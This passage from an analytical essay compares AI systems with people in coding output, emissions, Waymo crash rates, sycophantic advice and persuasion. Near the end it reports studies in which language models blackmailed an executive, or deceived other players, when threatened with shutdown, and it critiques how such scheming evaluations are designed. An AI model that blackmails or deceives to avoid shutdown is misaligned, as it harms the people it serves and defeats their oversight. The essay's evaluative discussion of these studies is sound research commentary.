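Developers' active days also rose, from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, so the increase per active day was closer to 1.7 times. Bug fixes grew the most, to 2.6 times the earlier number, but the study could not establish whether they repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. If a tool creates a fault and then helps to fix it, both pull requests count as output even though the software has not improved.

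Pull requests can also differ in how much they are checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of accepted pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests made without AI got more attention. Counting both kinds equally would credit AI-assisted developers with saving work, when part of that saving came from skipping review.

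*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied AI's effect on output using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% when developers added interactive coding agents and 180% when they added autonomous ones. But releases, the versions that developers publish for people to use, rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper. The paper also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. The measured effect of AI therefore depends on whether output means commits, releases or use.

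Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to do the other steps in making software, and these hold everything up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only about 0.25%. A simple model shows how strong this bottleneck could be. Suppose that software output $Y$ depends on coding $X$ and on the human work around it, $Z$:

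$$Y=\left(aX^{-3}+(1-a)Z^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and both inputs start at 1. If we choose $a=0.57$, 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, as in the study. Unlimited coding would produce only 1.33 times as many. The model simplifies the real process, and some of the extra code may still turn into releases later. But if the model is roughly right, these developers already have almost all the benefit they can get from faster coding alone.

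### Energy and emissions

Energy is the hardest case because people use it whether they are working or not. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, estimated that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. (They count carbon dioxide together with the equivalent amount of other greenhouse gases.)

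The estimate for people starts from a US resident's total emissions of 15 tonnes a year, or about 1.7 kg an hour. A writer who produces 300 words an hour needs 50 minutes for a page of 250 words, so the page is assigned the writer's emissions over that time, about 1,400 g. Using a laptop for those 50 minutes adds 27 g. An image takes 3.2 hours and comes to 5,500 g. The same page written by an Indian resident comes to only 180 g because the average Indian emits much less.

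The estimated emissions for AI are 2.2 g per ChatGPT query. Answering the query accounts for only 0.38 g. The other 1.84 g is a share of the emissions from training GPT-3, assuming that OpenAI retrained it every month and that it answered ten million queries a day. With ten times as many queries, the total would fall to about 0.6 g per query. The models behind these figures are long outdated, and newer ones may use much more or much less energy per page.

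The large ratios depend mainly on counting part of the writer's total emissions toward the page. If she stops writing, she still eats, heats her home and travels, so her emissions of 15 tonnes a year continue. She also spends the 50 minutes she saved on something else, which may cause more emissions than writing did. Having an AI write the page saves only the 27 g from her laptop, and only if she turns it off.

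The living footprint can be useful for dividing a country's emissions among its activities, but it doesn't measure how using AI would change those emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues' method is also inconsistent in how it divides emissions. They leave out the engineers who built the AI system, comparing this to leaving out the writer's parents. But the engineers' working hours go into producing text, like the writer's and unlike her parents' lives.

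The table applies Tomlinson and colleagues' figures to both accounts. In the second row, someone spends a minute writing a prompt and uses the first answer. In the third, the person asks for three drafts and spends 30 minutes prompting, reading and correcting. In the last, the person does the same for two pages because AI has made pages easier to produce.

| | Charging the living footprint | Charging only what would stop |
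|---|---|---|
| A person writes one page | 1,427 g | 27 g |
| AI writes one page, unchecked | 31 g | 3 g |
| AI writes one page, with retries and review | 863 g | 23 g |
| AI writes two pages, with retries and review | 1,726 g | 46 g |

Under the first account, almost all the emissions in the AI rows come from the person's time. One minute of prompting counts as 28 g, far more than the query itself. Under the second account, the unchecked AI page causes about a tenth of the emissions of the human page, but retries and review nearly eliminate the saving. If people then produce over 18% more pages, total emissions rise. The 30-minute figure is invented, and a faster editor would save more. But the programmers who produced 1.8 times as many pull requests show that an 18% increase is easily possible.

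At least one researcher has reached the opposite conclusion about programming. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) reports that its author's earlier research found language models likely to emit about ten times as much as manual development on comparable tasks. The paper mentions the figure only briefly and doesn't break it down, so the figure is weak evidence about programming in general. The paper also warns that present tools are very limited, especially for dividing training emissions among queries.

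A difference in accounting alone could reverse the result. Suppose an AI system needs 50 queries to write and test a piece of code that would take a programmer 50 minutes. At 2.2 g each, the queries emit 110 g. This is about a thirteenth of the programmer's 1,427 g if we count the living footprint, but about four times the 27 g if we count only the laptop. The choice of task could also reverse the result, since a system that needs many retries may use hundreds of queries.

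These per-task figures don't show AI's effect on total emissions, which also depends on how much people use AI and what they do with the time and money it saves. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates this effect with a version of DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. It projects that AI will increase emissions on balance unless governments adopt stricter climate policies, partly because of the rapid build-up of computing equipment. This could happen even if AI emits less than a person for every page it writes. The projection depends on uncertain assumptions, such as how quickly the equipment becomes cleaner.

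## Harm per unit of exposure: the case of driverless cars

To compare harm per unit of activity, someone has to record both the harm and the activity. Driving is one of the few activities for which both records exist. In the United States, police reports record people's crashes, and government agencies estimate how many miles people drive. Since 2021, companies that run driverless cars have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, a robotaxi company, also publishes its mileage.

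The comparison then needs only four numbers:

$$\text{reduction}=1-\frac{c_A/m_A}{c_H/m_H}$$

Here $c$ is the number of crashes and $m$ the number of miles, with $A$ for the driverless cars and $H$ for human drivers. If driverless cars have 20 crashes in 10 million miles and human drivers have 60 in 15 million, the rates are 2 and 4 per million miles, a reduction of 50%. Comparing the raw counts would give 67%.

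Miles per crash can also be misleading, because equal increases in it don't mean equal reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash means 50% fewer crashes over the same distance, but going from 750,000 to 1 million means only 25% fewer.

### Matching the crashes and the miles

The formula is useful only if "crash" and "mile" mean the same thing for both kinds of driver. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. Waymo (2025) had to adjust its data when NHTSA changed the rule for driverless cars partway through the series. For its main comparisons, it uses crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are easier to identify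 in both sets of records.

A fair comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list crashes. In 2022, American police reported 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

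Vehicle and road type also have to match. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human-driven passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025). Waymo's public figures use the same approach and leave out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little without a human driver.

Location is harder to match, because crash rates vary within a city. If people had 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and did a fifth of their driving downtown, they would average 2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that did four-fifths of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a rate of 5, which people would average if they split their driving the same way. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark, the human crash rate it uses for comparison, in this way, using crash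 and mileage data for small areas of each city.

The last step corrects for crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true rate.

Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, because the mileage data don't show when people drive. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says the share of its miles driven overnight is about four times the average driver's. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the lack of adjustment probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

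### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company gives these rates per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
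| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury rates correspond to about 180 crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 that people would have had over the same distance. The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, the result is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

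The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car has less control over being hit by another vehicle than over hitting one.

The human benchmark depends on several estimates, including a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. This check is deliberately harsh, since people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported. But the estimate that 32% go unreported is national, and the share may differ from city to city.

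The second check compares Waymo's San Francisco cars with the human benchmark for Phoenix. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco, where its cars had 0.67 per million miles against a human benchmark of 6.71. The Phoenix benchmark is only 1.95, which would make the reduction about 66%. Removing the correction as well would lower it to about 49%.

San Francisco's streets are probably more dangerous than Phoenix's, so the human rate in Phoenix is too strict a standard for Waymo's cars in San Francisco. But the human benchmark is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only 1.2 times as high. Either Waymo's cars handle crowded streets unusually well, or the San Francisco benchmark is too high.

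### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded the driverless-car crashes that people wouldn't have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, so the records covered only 977 incidents. The researchers left out incidents that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or occurred while the automation was off, along with two with incomplete descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

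They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had travelled about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the researchers' judgements, which matter a great deal. The table applies different rules to their counts:

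| Waymo crashes included | Number | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 88% fewer |
| Those a person would have or might have reported | 64 | 68% fewer |
| Every incident that passed the first checks | 372 | 83% more |

The last row compares minor bumps with crashes serious enough for a police report, so it is not a fair comparison. But it shows how someone could use real federal data to conclude that Waymo's cars are much worse than people.

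Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs that the police had been involved, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the "no" ones. They concluded that, if anything, they had counted too many crashes, but their totals don't clearly support this. Because "no" was by far the largest group, these percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages held for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes would have involved the police, and the reduction would be 59%. However, police may come to a minor robotaxi crash for reasons that wouldn't apply to an ordinary car.

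The study's method is independent of Waymo, but its mileage and crash descriptions came from the company. Operators' descriptions can leave things out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to sort the federal reports with a similar rule. In 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the model marked the crash as not worth reporting to the police because the written description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this particular mistake by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

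### Why San Francisco looks different

The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for a meaningful comparison. The San Francisco figure is also uncertain. Waymo had 25 crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, so the true reduction could be from about 4% to 58%.

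Chance doesn't explain the whole difference between 35% and Waymo's 90%. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's covers injuries. If we count only injury crashes in the IIHS data, the reduction in San Francisco is about 75%, although this estimate is based on just five Waymo crashes.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the human side. The next table compares the two sets of human injury rates, after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

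| City | Human rate in the IIHS study | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

The two sources cover different years but agree almost exactly on Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the one from Teoh and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars mostly drove within San Francisco during those years. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the places where its cars drive most.

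Waymo's choice seems better for judging how its cars compare with people on the same streets. Teoh and colleagues argue that theirs is reasonable because people drive throughout an urban area, and simpler because official mileage figures exist for the whole area. Waymo's method needs mileage estimates for much smaller areas, and if the estimates for downtown are too low, the human crash rate there will look too high. Waymo publishes the crashes and miles for each area, so other researchers can check the estimates.

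The IIHS mileage data also has problems. Official estimates of driving in the San Francisco area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashed vehicles fell slightly, so the human crash rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage. They say their overall conclusions still hold, but the lower human rate makes Waymo's reduction in San Francisco look smaller.

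### Empty cars and missing miles

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers injury rates regardless of how well the car drives. Jang measured this effect across all companies' driverless cars. In the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

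An empty car has no occupants to injure, but its airbags still deploy in a crash. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes, 82%, is the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably aren't the main reason for its low injury rate.

Other driverless-car companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang's study roughly estimates how much a driverless car drives from the number of crashes in which another vehicle hits it from behind. If two kinds of car are equally likely to be hit this way per mile, the one that hits other vehicles more often, relative to how often it is hit, is the worse driver.

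In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time one hit them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Without Waymo, the ratio is 0.14, but the confidence interval then runs from 0 to 0.45 because there were so few crashes. The method would make driverless cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so caused others to hit them more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven ones, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind at Waymo.

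### How many miles would show that fewer people die?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet has few to count. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Suppose that deaths happen independently at a constant rate $r$ per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, a clean record would become less and less likely as they drove further. It would have only a 5% chance when

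$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}=\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

If driverless cars drove 275 million miles without a death, we could say with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that the formula requires for deaths, but the formula assumes that nobody has died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately in its published results, and says it hasn't driven far enough to reach a statistically significant conclusion about them.

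The national death rate is also the wrong standard for Waymo, because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles, and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data are a better match. On city streets in Waymo's areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars drove 136 million miles without a fatal crash, we could be 95% confident that their rate is lower than that. Over Waymo's total distance, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. We could have the same confidence if Waymo's cars had been in at most one, but two would fall just short.

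A record with no deaths would still leave the actual death rate very uncertain. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars as dangerous as human drivers would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles before their death rate could be estimated to within 20%. That is more than 30 times the distance Waymo has driven.

The calculation also assumes that every mile is equally informative about the next one. Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times, and its totals combine all the versions. A new version might be better than the average of the old ones, or it might have a fault that appears in the whole fleet at once. Miles on one kind of road also aren't evidence about another kind. A colleague of Thomas had noted that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Thomas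 (2016) added that the cars must face the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo covered nearly that distance mainly by selling rides to the public. It therefore got strong evidence on injuries after people had started using the cars, and it is still gathering evidence on deaths.

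### The average driver or an attentive one?

All these comparisons use the average human driver, and the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, and consider both legitimate standards.

The human average is the right standard for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, because drunk and tired drivers are part of that traffic. Waymo gives this reason for using the average, and also cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

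For someone who always drives sober and pays attention, careful drivers are a more relevant comparison than average drivers when deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired and distracted drivers do a tenth of the driving but have half of the injury crashes. The other drivers would then have 2.09 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for all drivers. Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than theirs, rather than 82% lower than the average. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if they crashed 82% less often than average.

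A stricter standard may matter more for deaths. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If sober drivers' death rate were 41% below the national average, driverless cars would need about 466 million miles without a death to match it, instead of 275 million. This estimate is rough because alcohol didn't necessarily cause every one of those crashes.

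No one can calculate the crash rate of attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention. It is easier to compare Waymo with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The stricter standard made little difference, but drivers of newer cars can also be drunk or distracted, so this is still not a comparison with attentive drivers.

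Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that being safer than human drivers is not enough, because they set such a low standard. It also notes that crash counts leave out other dangers, such as robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles or passing stopped school buses. It favors investment in public transport instead, where far fewer people die per trip or mile than in cars. For someone who would otherwise have taken the bus, a robotaxi's safety should be compared with that of the bus rather than the average driver.

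The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, thinks the double standard instead favors human drivers. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

### The collision in Santa Monica

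Waymo has a model of an attentive driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It uses the model to analyze individual collisions rather than crash rates, by estimating how such a driver would have responded to the same emergency.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, she had got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour. She reported minor injuries.

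Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference is substantial because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph.

The company said this demonstrated its system's safety benefit. *It did brake* (electrive, 2026) criticised the statement for expressing no regret to the girl or her family. *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (Santa Monica Next) reports growing criticism from labour leaders and calls for Waymo to suspend its service.

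A more serious problem is that the comparison starts too late. The modelled driver faces "this same situation", so he is already doing 17 mph when the girl appears. An attentive person might have slowed down well before that. NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the regulator as asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

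The legal speed limit doesn't answer that question. The limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the approach speed matters. Assume that a driver brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, and that the girl appears at the same distance from the car whatever its speed. If a driver who approaches at 17 mph hits her at 14, the same driver approaching at 12 mph would stop before reaching her, as long as he takes at least a third of a second to react, as almost anyone would. The Waymo would also have stopped in time if it had approached more slowly.

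Waymo's car may have reacted better from 17 mph than an attentive person would have, as the company's model indicates, but the model can't show that an attentive person would have been driving that fast. It starts when the child appears, so it measures only the reaction. A crash rate reflects both speed and reaction, because a driver who slows down near schools has fewer crashes per mile.

### Why chatbots and software agents are harder to compare

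*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that comparisons of other AI systems in use must match outcomes, exposure and conditions in the same way. But chatbots and software agents lack most of the records that make such comparisons possible for cars.

Other AI systems lack a good measure of exposure. For driverless cars, a mile of city driving is a reasonable unit because most miles involve similar risks, and researchers can separate freeways from local streets. Developers of other systems could count conversations or actions, but a thousand requests for birthday poems create less opportunity for harm than one session in which an agent has permission to change a company's database. Counting them equally would make a system look safer whenever more people used it for poems.

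Many harms are also harder to notice than a crash. When two cars collide, the people involved usually know at once. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the harm may appear weeks later, and the user and the developer may both fail to connect it with the conversation. Public collections of AI incidents, such as the two that Hoffmann and Frase compared, contain only the cases that somebody noticed and reported. Developers know how much people use their systems but don't see most of what happens afterwards.

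Data on human error in office work is missing as well. Police forces have recorded crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a national record of how often office workers delete the wrong folder, or of how many times they could have done so.

A comparison is more realistic inside a single organisation. A company that logs every change to its files could calculate what share of the changes made by its staff, and what share of those made by its software agents, someone later had to undo. It would still have to compare changes made to similar kinds of files with similar permissions, and check whether people were equally likely to notice mistakes by colleagues and by agents.

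## Comparing mistakes and misconduct, one by one and in aggregate

An evaluator can take a single case and ask what a person would have done in the same position, even when nobody has counted the opportunities for harm. For example, if a chatbot tells a man that he was right to read his wife's messages, the evaluator can compare the reply with what people would have told him. Repeating this for thousands of cases gives a human rate to compare with the chatbot's.

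### Advice from chatbots and from strangers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The researchers gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct such as deception or self-harm. Among the replies that took a clear position, they measured the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

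People who answered the advice requests endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time. The models did so "47% more" on average, which could mean 47 percentage points more (86%) or 1.47 times as often (57%). The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, which suggests percentage points, but the gap is large on either reading.

On the forum posts, the models told users that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum's vote had gone against the writer, though some individual voters probably took the writer's side. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions, but the paper gives no human rate for those.

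The human answers came from professional advice columnists and the Reddit replies with the most votes. Neither the columnists nor the Reddit users have an ongoing relationship with the person asking. A friend might well be kinder, so a chatbot's answers are probably closer to a friend's than to a stranger's.

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, rated the chatbot's replies as better, and were more willing to use it again. This is good evidence that sycophancy affects people's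 judgement. But both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than a friend who always takes your side.

### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

Comparisons of influence have a much stronger human baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted them.

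| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person, and even the highest estimate was four points below AI's.

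AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI system replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. As with AlphaStar, a slowed-down system is better for comparing quality, but anyone who uses AI to persuade people will run it at full speed.

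The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. But the canvassers had to type, which they probably hadn't done in most of their previous conversations.

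When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and people's from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no remaining effect of either AI or people on a new decision about giving.

The study compares the ability to persuade, which a swindler could use, but it doesn't measure harm, and persuading someone to support a children's charity is not misconduct. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The number of factual claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

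### Blackmail without a baseline

Studies of deception and other misconduct rarely include a human comparison as good as this one. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put language models in a fictional company, where each model learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, and that the lowest rate among the leading models was 79%, for DeepSeek-R1. These models are out of date, but what to compare such rates with is still an open question.

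*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that studies of this kind often have no hypothesis and no control condition. It compares them to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects relied on striking anecdotes until Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

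Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies find only that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour. Perfection is a poor standard of comparison, in their view, because random variation will produce some lapses in any system. For example, one study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model may have just played badly. Another study told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did so. They point out that we would also expect this from a model that just follows instructions.

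The blackmail study has a related problem. Its lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team kept removing the model's harmless options. If a model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they added that he was on a plane. Lynch defends the study by saying that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Anthropic also stated that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a situation built to produce it, and can't be used to estimate how often it would do so in an office.

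A good control changes only one thing. *Lying to Win* (2026), for instance, had three models play the same game with and without a threat of being shut down. No model deceived without the threat. With it, Qwen-3-235B deceived in 42% of games, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, and GPT-4o in none. We can therefore attribute the lies to the threat.

This kind of control still doesn't tell us what people would do. In *Four Bridges* (2026), another game, models with secret information deceived the other players in anywhere from 6% of runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 100% (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6). People bluff at poker without anyone doubting their honesty at work, so these percentages would be easier to interpret alongside a rate for human players. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) does include people, who competed with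 language models at rewriting statements to fool a program that detects lies. But that measures skill at deceiving, which someone can have without being inclined to use it.

The matching human situation is also unclear. We would expect few employees to resort to blackmail to keep a job, but many people would do it to avoid being killed, and most of us would excuse them. A human baseline for the blackmail study would therefore depend almost entirely on whether participants thought of being shut down as like losing a job or like being killed.

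One reply to this line of criticism is that some conduct is unacceptable in a deployed system whatever people would do. A bank doesn't excuse a cashier who steals on the grounds that others would have been tempted too. In the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks for substantially more honesty than many people practise, since many think it's fine to claim to love a gift they dislike (thezvi quotes the passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). And if a developer claims that its model never blackmails anyone, a single clear case refutes the claim, with or without a control.

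This reply is right about whether a system meets its developer's standard, but it doesn't help predict what happens when the system takes over work from people. Suppose that 2% of employees would leak a confidential file in some situation and that an AI system would do so 1% of the time. The system breaks a rule against ever leaking files, but using it in place of employees would halve the number of leaks.

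That prediction requires realistic rates for both AI and people, and most tests don't provide them even for AI. Anthropic advises caution about frequency estimates from its own audits, because the search was designed to find failures and may have suited some models better than others. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) avoids contrived scenarios by looking for incidents in real use, but collections of incidents don't show how much use the incidents came from, which is needed to calculate a rate.

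### Fifty mistakes spread out or all at once

Even if we had reliable error rates for people and AI systems, and the rates were equal, the harm could be very different. An office that decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and gets 5% of them wrong can expect 50 errors a day, whether 1,000 people decide one claim each or one program decides them all.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000\times0.05\times0.95}$, or about 7, so almost every day will have between 30 and 70 errors. At the other extreme, all the decisions fail together, so the office gets everything right on 95% of days and everything wrong on the other 5%. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is $1000\times\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}$, or about 218.

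Real errors fall somewhere in between. If $n$ is the number of decisions, $p$ the error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between errors on any two decisions, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
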